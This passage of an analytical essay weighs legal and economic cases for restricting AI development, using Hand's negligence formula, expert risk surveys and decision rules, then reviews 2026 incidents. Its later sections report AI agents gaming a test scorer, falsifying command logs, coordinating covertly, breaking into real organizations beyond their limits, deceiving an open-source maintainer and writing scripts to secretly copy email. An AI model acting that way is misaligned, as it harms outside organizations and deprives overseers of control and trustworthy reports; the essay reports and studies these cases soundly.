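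The objection about rivals is the hardest to answer. An injunction binds the defendants and people who act with them, not a laboratory in China or an American company that nobody sued. An injunction won by Florida would have an even narrower reach, because the provision the state relies on makes an injunction effective "throughout the state", and OpenAI does not need to train its models there. If another developer would soon build the same dangerous system, a freeze might delay the catastrophe only briefly, or let a less careful developer take the lead.

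The nonprofits respond that the United States could negotiate limits with China, and that a pause need not weaken the American position if the two countries agree. But a California judge cannot order such an agreement. The nonprofits can also argue that one company's danger does not excuse another's, just as a mine cannot keep polluting a lake because a second mine might open. This argument works well for local harm, such as a hacked company, because stopping one developer prevents the damage it would have done, but it works poorly for a global catastrophe that any leading developer could cause.

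A court order could help companies that want to slow down. Competitors who agree privately to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, but a company that stops because a judge ordered it to has a much better defense. Bot Mutiny reports a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

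## Weighing a disaster of unknown probability

Judge Posner modeled his formula for injunctions on an older one for negligence, which comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge full of government flour had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sunk. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on whether

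B < P × L

In Judge Learned Hand's formula, B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident, and L the loss it would cause. Hand thought the owner of a barge in a crowded wartime harbor should have had an attendant on board during working hours.

Hand put no numbers into his formula, and he treated the precaution as if it would prevent the accident. A limit on AI development might only make a disaster less likely, so P has to be the *reduction* in probability that the limit causes.

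Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying the next generation of AI would cost $500 billion and that the disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points, because 0.5 percent of $100 trillion is $500 billion. If estimates of the reduction range from 0.001 to 5 percentage points, the expected benefit ranges from $1 billion, which is 1/500 of the cost, to $5 trillion, which is ten times the cost.

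Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on how much it lowers the risk, but people who argue about AI usually quote the total risk. A delay that lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent brings a benefit of $100 billion, which is less than it costs. Lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.3 percent brings $700 billion, which is more than the delay costs. Someone who puts the total risk much higher may therefore have the weaker case for a particular delay.

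The result also depends on how people combine estimates that lie so far apart. Suppose five advisers put the reduction at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 points. The median, 0.1 points, is worth $100 billion and counts against the delay. The average, about 1.2 points, is worth $1.2 trillion and counts in favor, but most of it comes from one adviser's estimate. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. The average is the right figure for Hand's formula if the five estimates describe one person's uncertainty, but if they are five people's guesses, it gives the most alarmed adviser more influence than the other four together.

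### What experts estimate

Four large surveys have asked experts for probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) spent months trying to change each other's minds. Twenty-nine AI experts and 88 superforecasters gave final answers on extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, shows the spread of their answers.

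In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It randomly gave them different versions of the question, according to its *FAQ* on methods. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the answers an expert panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

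| Survey | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3%; middle half of answers 0.25% to 12% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38%; a quarter of answers above 1% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Varied | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
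| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Mean 21.5% without new safeguards |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the questions asked. A loss of $100 billion is a thousandth of the disaster in the example above, so averaging the 21.5 percent with an estimate of extinction would be a mistake. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

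*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, criticized how the AI Impacts survey framed its question. AI Impacts replies that it randomly assigned versions of the question to check for this problem, and that the median was 5 or 10 percent in each. That answers the worry about particular words, but it doesn't show that the researchers surveyed had any good way of arriving at a number.

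Saeri and colleagues come closest to estimating what Hand's formula requires. They also asked experts how likely each catastrophe would be if governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps against AI risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent, and the one for AI systems pursuing the wrong goals fell by 8 points, to 9 percent. A drop of 9.5 points is worth $9.5 billion if the loss is $100 billion, but $9.5 trillion if it is $100 trillion, and Saeri and colleagues asked only whether the loss would exceed $100 billion. They admit that their short description of the steps may have led experts to imagine different policies. Their question was also about cost-effective safeguards rather than a halt.

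The gap between 2 and 10 percent in the 2026 survey comes from experts comparing a world where AI remains a capable assistant with one where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. It doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down, because the experts were not predicting the effect of any law, and a law might slow rapid progress only slightly.

Prominent individuals disagree even more. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks it is less likely than an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, called 10 percent not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it",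 according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a separate survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favor that policy even with a fairly low estimate of the danger.

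### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, take Hinton's admission much further. They argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI, because none of the three ways of deriving a probability works for this risk.

Induction works from past cases. A car insurer can predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the answer by 20 percent. Human extinction from AI has no comparable reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but nobody can infer from these whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line of deaths from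 AI would probably yield a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

Deducing a disaster's probability requires a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated when machines will match people by assuming that the machines will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that estimate were right, it wouldn't show whether people could control the machines.

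That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of an AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months of argument. The reasons participants gave were mostly speculation anyone might offer.

A good track record does not make these guesses reliable, because it is almost no evidence of skill at judging rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so rates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Telling them apart by their scores with 95 percent confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. People who worry about AI may also be more likely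 to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which would push the estimates up.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting beliefs into numbers because others can then check who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to forecast next year's capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts. It doesn't solve the problem they see with forecasting extinction, because nobody would be alive to check a forecast that came true.

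Two writers in Breakthrough Journal made a related criticism in November 2026. They have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and they claim no special knowledge of AI. They want people to examine each path to disaster and the assumptions and mathematics behind any figure, and they think the AI debate pays too much attention to extinction. Their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people or more. It found that deliberately heating the climate could plausibly cause extinction. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over enough factories to heat the planet could not also build more warheads.

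They are right that a nuclear war needn't kill everyone to be worth preventing. But dropping extinction as the standard doesn't necessarily weaken the case for restriction, since smaller catastrophes are also more likely. Examining each path to disaster still requires judgment. If a disaster requires five steps and each has a 50 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the disaster has about a 3 percent chance. At 80 percent per step, it has about a 33 percent chance. An analyst can defend an estimate for each step more easily than one overall guess, but modest disagreements about the steps produce very different totals, and a list of paths leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

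### Refusing to estimate is also a choice

Lawmakers who reject every estimate still have to allow the next model or delay it. With the invented figures above, a lawmaker who compares costs and benefits and votes against the delay is acting as if it would lower the risk by less than 0.5 points, while one who votes for it is acting as if the reduction were larger. They don't have to name a precise probability, but they do have to decide whether a reduction above or below 0.5 points is more believable.

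A reader made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They had concluded that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader asked how they could be confident about what would raise that risk if nobody can forecast it. They had also recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted policies that would help if it is high as well.

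Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge that they are choosing blindly by arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, those who want the limit must therefore justify their probability estimates. For the same reason, they set aside the possibility that forecasters *under*estimate the danger. This rule restates premise 4 of the "imagined fears" argument. It is a defensible way to decide which side loses when nobody knows the probability, but it provides no evidence that the danger is small. It also protects some people's freedom better than others', because the people an AI disaster would harm have not agreed to the risk.

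### Rules for deep uncertainty

Economists call a situation risky when they can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. When they cannot, they call it deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. Several decision rules are designed to work without probabilities.

#### Maximin

The best-known rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the choice is between losing $500 billion for certain and possibly losing $100 trillion, maximin requires accepting the certain loss.

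The maximin rule is absurd if applied to every decision. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone who lives in New York and can take a dull job there or a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so maximin requires the person to stay in New York.

Sunstein, the critic of the strong precautionary principle, also thinks maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators. He finds it more attractive when officials can't assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, and they can avoid it without giving up a great deal or creating an equally large danger. He also accepts that removing the worst case can make sense when it is fairly likely, or so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs the cost of removing it. In those cases, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends the precaution.

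AI may meet the first two conditions, but a long halt would mean giving up a great deal, and some people believe it could lead to a war. Maximin also works badly for a restriction that lowers the risk without eliminating it. Suppose a delay would cost society $500 billion and halve the chance of disaster. The worst outcome of the delay is that society spends the money and the disaster happens anyway, which is worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing. Because maximin ignores probabilities, halving the danger has no value under the rule, which can support only a restriction that makes the disaster impossible.

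#### Keeping options open

Irreversibility is a better argument for delay. If a decision is permanent and useful information is expected, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

In another example with invented numbers, a new AI system would bring $2 trillion in benefits if it is safe, but there is a 1 percent chance that it would cause a $100 trillion disaster. Releasing it now is worth $0.98 trillion on average (99 percent of 2, minus 1 percent of 100). Waiting a year costs $0.5 trillion. If researchers would learn during that year whether the system is safe, the developer could release it only if it is. Waiting would then be worth $1.48 trillion on average (99 percent of 2, minus 0.5), so it is the better choice even though an immediate release would also be profitable on average.

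The advantage of waiting depends entirely on what people learn during the year. If the research would catch a dangerous system only half the time, waiting is worth $0.98 trillion, the same as releasing now. If researchers learn nothing, waiting is worth $0.48 trillion, half a trillion dollars less than releasing now. A pause therefore needs a research plan, and a ban on more capable systems could be self-defeating if researchers need those systems to study their dangers.

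Waiting can also cause permanent losses. Patients may die before an AI-designed drug that could have saved them arrives, and a country that loses its technical lead may not regain it. But a pause is still easier to reverse than extinction, which favors short, fixed-term pauses over open-ended ones.

#### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines as the capacity to adapt to advanced AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they made it their main approach to catastrophic risks and called for policies that reduce uncertainty. They develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

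They take the early internet as their model. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, distributing fixes faster, and paying people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and they are now used mainly for defense.

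Narayanan and Kapoor want schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies to get similar help against AI-assisted hackers. Against biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures work even if the attacker uses a foreign model or no AI at all, so their value depends less on the disputed probabilities. But they need money and cooperation from many institutions, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has been poor at providing either.

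Resilience suits a series of survivable attacks, but it would do much less if the first serious failure were permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this limitation because they expect people to remain in control of AI and think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both that view and the practice of giving low priority to risks deemed "speculative". The two sides disagree about the facts, because resilience is adequate only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about control.

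### Pascal's mugging

Some opponents of restriction object that a tiny chance of a vast loss could justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward. However small a chance Pascal gives the promise, some reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

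Hand's formula behaves like Posner's when L grows without limit. Suppose someone counts ten quadrillion future lives as lost in an extinction and values each at $10 million. A delay costing $500 billion would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by five in a trillion. Nobody can tell whether a delay would change the risk by that much, or in which direction. With stakes this large, the same reasoning could justify the delay, its opposite, or an action with no evident connection to the risk.

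Narayanan and Kapoor think a form of this reasoning, which they compare to Pascal's wager about God, has convinced some people that the risk of extinction from AI should be society's top priority. The objection is sound against anyone who argues from astronomical stakes and a probability nobody can support with evidence, but not against an estimate of 10 percent, or even 0.1 percent. People insure their houses against fires less likely than that in any one year. When the EPA cleans up toxic waste sites, it usually treats lifetime cancer risks between one in 10,000 and one in a million as the acceptable range.

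There is no agreed probability at which ordinary caution turns into Pascal's mugging. Around one in a million, the quality of the evidence probably matters more than the number. The EPA can draw on laboratory and medical studies, and it makes the same kind of decision about many sites, so its errors partly average out. An invented estimate of one in a billion deserves to be ignored.

The relevant probability is again the amount by which a rule would reduce the risk. A person can reasonably believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and still propose a minor rule that would change that chance by only one in a billion. In the example at the beginning, the delay had to lower the risk by one part in 200, which is far too large for this objection to apply. An opponent who thinks there is no evidence for that figure should rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument instead of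 invoking Pascal.

### The risks that restriction creates

Restrictions can also cause deaths. Bostrom told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock" for humanity, and its supporters hope for longer lives and cures for diseases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advanced AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine and a halt would delay this by one year. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 80,000. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the required reduction would be one in 8,000.

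This threshold is much lower than 0.5 percentage points because the earlier example counted only money and a smaller disaster. If a short pause reduces the risk, medical benefits are therefore a weaker argument against it than they first seem. The argument gets stronger as the pause gets longer, and stronger still if the pause wouldn't make anyone safer.

Restricting AI could concentrate power, a danger that economic figures leave out. A government that licenses models decides which companies may build them and what the public may use. If only a few firms can meet the conditions, the rules protect those firms from competition. But unrestricted AI could concentrate power too. Experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave an 18 percent chance that AI-driven concentration of power would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, falling to 11 percent with pragmatic safeguards. Assuming rapid AI progress,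 the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. A restriction has to be judged on whether it concentrates power more than unrestricted AI would.

Emergency powers may also outlast the fear that produced them. New Humanist argues that laws against AI risk should be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible, and notes that even the EU's AI Act, which went through a full democratic process, has periodic reviews but no expiry date. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand US government surveillance. They worry more about AI because each new general-purpose technology could become a reason for further controls on what people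 may build, publish and research.

Their other example, the encryption export rules behind the *Bernstein* case, is less discouraging. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. So governments sometimes give up such powers, although in this case an industry wanted the rules gone and programmers were willing to sue. With an expiry date, lawmakers who want to keep a restriction would have to argue for it again, with whatever evidence has appeared since.

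Finally, rivals may keep developing AI, as they could after a court order that binds only the companies sued. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the techniques for building AI are widely known, and adversaries, especially other states, can match the leading models within months. A restriction that isn't international might therefore delay rivals by only months. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair software or researchers learned something important, as in the example of option value.

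In Hand's formula, rivals affect the benefit of a restriction, because they change how much risk it removes. Suppose that a halt by the leading American developers would lower the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points if nobody replaced them. If there is a 75 percent chance that a rival soon builds the same systems just as carelessly, the expected reduction is only 0.5 points, and a halt that costs $500 billion barely breaks even. If the rival is less careful than the American developers, the halt could even increase the risk.

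## What the evidence on catastrophic AI risk shows

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, but investigators can check whether the events that would lead to one have begun. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said it was critical for policymakers to have "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". He is president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

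### Five steps to a catastrophe

Most of the AI catastrophes that people fear would take five steps. First, a model has a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking or biology. Second, the model, or a person using it, applies that skill harmfully. Third, safeguards such as filters, sealed test environments or human monitors fail. Fourth, the harm spreads beyond its first victims, and fifth, nobody can reverse it.

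| Step | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a dangerous capability | Hacking: observed in the world. Biology: shown in tests, with mixed results | Break-ins by AI agents; developers' assessments; a laboratory trial with novices |
| The model or a user applies it harmfully | Hacking: observed in the world. Biology: inferred | Unsanctioned attacks on real organizations |
| Safeguards fail | Observed in the world | Agents under test reached outside systems, and developers noticed late |
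| The harm spreads | Small scale: observed in the world. Catastrophic scale: inferred | Agents moved between several companies' systems |
| Nobody can reverse it | Inferred | People regained control after each known incident |

"Observed in the world" means only that a step has happened at least once in some form. An agent that can break into a software company may be unable to break into a power grid, and a developer that misses a small intrusion for a week might notice a larger one immediately. Assigning the observed steps a probability of 100 percent and multiplying by a guess for the rest would therefore be a mistake.

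### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn a particular flaw in a program into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

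The incident began with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be attacked in the way the test requires. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The effort was wasted because most of the agents already had the answers by cheating, and OpenAI's scorer did not run the extra check they were trying to beat.

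In their written reasoning, the agents often identified the attack as unauthorized. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure but went ahead after another posted "GO" on the board. Some agents declined to take part, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. The company connected it to the attack the next day, then told Hugging Face that the agents were OpenAI's. By 20 July, agents had also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's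 research clusters. OpenAI says customer data was not affected.

OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were getting out of their test environments. An internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant. They closed the route agents had been using and restarted the tests, but agents found another within days. The third step in the table therefore involved both human and software failures.

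The independent investigation also has limits. Three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model may have made errors or described the agents too charitably. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the records of some commands to test ways of fooling the scorer.

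The figures for scale are fairly reliable because they come from message logs as well as transcripts. The account of the agents' reasons is less certain. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for people who worry about catastrophe.

### Two more sets of break-ins

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs.

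Those nine runs were not independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The rate might be quite different in another test.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert and have found no resulting real-world harm. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes in ways nobody wanted. AISI likewise concludes that the agent deceived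 people as a by-product of pursuing its task.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests for incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, models broke into the systems of three real organizations. If that rate held elsewhere, about 43 of every million similar runs would include a break-in, so a developer that tests on a large scale cannot treat the rate as zero.

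In the most serious of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. In the third, an unreleased model got into one company's application. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, three months before the review.

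### Do faulty tests explain the incidents?

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment. A model that treats a real company as part of the exercise under those conditions has been misinformed, so its behavior is weak evidence of what it would do with accurate information.

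This explanation accounts less well for what the models did once they had evidence that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognized this in its reasoning and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but admits that three different incidents are not a controlled comparison.

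AISI also found faults in its tests. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. AISI also had not told the agents not to deceive people or attack outside systems, because it had assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told. But in some runs, agents went beyond their limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

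OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, before the July test. The company found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal model, and it thinks training may have reinforced the cheating. A faulty test can explain why agents misbehaved during that test, but not why the tendency was already growing.

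A better reason for reassurance is that all three organizations had switched off safeguards that public users encounter. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

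These findings suggest that ordinary products are much safer than the incidents alone would imply. They are less reassuring about future models, which developers have to run inside their own companies before anyone knows which safeguards are adequate. The three disclosures are also not independent warnings, because they all came from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 each appeared in two of them.

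On 18 November, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspected that the behavior was a side effect of training but was not sure.

None of the incidents required a hostile machine. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This counts against stories about AI that hates people, but the lack of hostility does little to help the company whose servers the agents entered.

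Whether these events count as "loss of control" depends on the definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that significant losses of control are already happening. A UN scientific panel uses the term for when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In July OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents, but it could stop them once it understood what they were doing. That was a temporary loss of control, rather than the lasting one that people fear as a catastrophe.

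### Dangerous skills in hacking and biology

Developers also publish their own judgments about what their models could do. OpenAI wrote in August that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". On 1 September, in the post *Path to Astra*, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. A developer may apply such a label because it cannot rule the capability out, so the label is weaker evidence than an actual break-in. The July attack, though, showed that some models are capable hackers.

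People are also using AI to break into computer systems. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, an FBI alert of 13 November warned that hackers were using an AI-driven tool to automate attacks, from the first survey of a target to the theft of data. The magazine's account is secondhand, taken from a newspaper report, but it concerns deliberate misuse outside any laboratory.

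The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check either judgment.

The best public experiment found no clear benefit to beginners from using language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted basic tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the first group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the second.

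This result should be taken seriously because the trial measured hands-on work. A model may answer biology exam questions very well and still be of little help to someone who has never handled living cells. Many warnings about AI and biological weapons are based on the assumption that written advice can replace hands-on experience, and in the trial it mostly did not.

The result does not rule out a real effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, AI could have more than doubled a novice's chances or cut them by more than half. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain these differences. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

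It also tested novices, whereas Anthropic's warning is about groups that already have money and expertise, so both could be right. Until somebody repeats the trial with newer models or more skilled participants, the fear that a chatbot will let an amateur make a biological weapon has little experimental support. The fear that it will speed up a capable team's work rests mainly on developers' own assessments.

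### Four objections to the feared path

#### General intelligence as an illusion

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in a late 2025 *Journal of Cyber Policy* paper that artificial general intelligence is an unscientific myth. He says the idea rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have goals and a drive to preserve themselves, and that superior intelligence brings unlimited physical power. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* summarizes the paper.

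The point about generality is an objection to the first step in the table. The 2026 incidents hardly affect it, because the agents involved needed only skill with computers. For the same reason, a model with narrower skills can still be dangerous even if Mueller is right about general intelligence.

His objection to treating machines as if they had desires applies to the second step, and the incidents partly support him. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. At OpenAI, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. But the agents attacked real companies without any such drive, so the second step does not depend on one.

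Mueller's favorite example is a boat-racing video game in which an AI learned to score points by circling instead of finishing the race. He calls this a glitch in the reward system that programmers can fix. OpenAI, in explaining the Hugging Face attack, cites the same game as an early case of a model earning a reward in an unintended way. The company had put significant effort into finding and fixing such glitches, which became more complex as its models improved. Programmers may well be able to correct each one, but in July they did so only after the damage had occurred.

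The incidents do not refute Mueller's argument about the last two steps, which concern physical power, because the agents operated entirely inside computers that other people owned, powered and could switch off.

#### Physical limits

In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, four AI researchers (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) develop this last argument further. They are responding to the May 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They accept that AI could cause extinction but consider it extremely unlikely.

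They point out that one species usually drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment. AI does none of these today, and it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Before AI could operate without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each of these steps would be a visible "checkpoint" at which people could intervene, as would giving AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.

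This is the best objection to the fourth and fifth steps, and nothing that happened in 2026 refutes it. Being able to get into a company's servers is far from being able to run a mine. But the incidents do weaken two of the objection's supporting assumptions.

One assumption is that people will act at the checkpoints. OpenAI staff saw a warning sign in May, but the company did not recognize its importance until July. A fully automated economy would be much harder to overlook than messages hidden in a software service, but people might still not understand its significance in time.

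Another claim is that a superintelligent AI would recognize its dependence on people and try to preserve them. In early July, OpenAI's agents used an internal service so heavily that it broke down, even though they relied on it to communicate. Those agents were not superintelligent, and a more capable system might plan better, but the episode shows that a system can damage something it depends on.

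Richards and colleagues also set a high bar by focusing on extinction caused by a superintelligent AI. They accept that flawed, less intelligent systems could be involved in the deaths of millions, for instance if governments connected them to nuclear weapons. They and many of their opponents therefore worry about some of the same catastrophes.

#### Speculation in the literature

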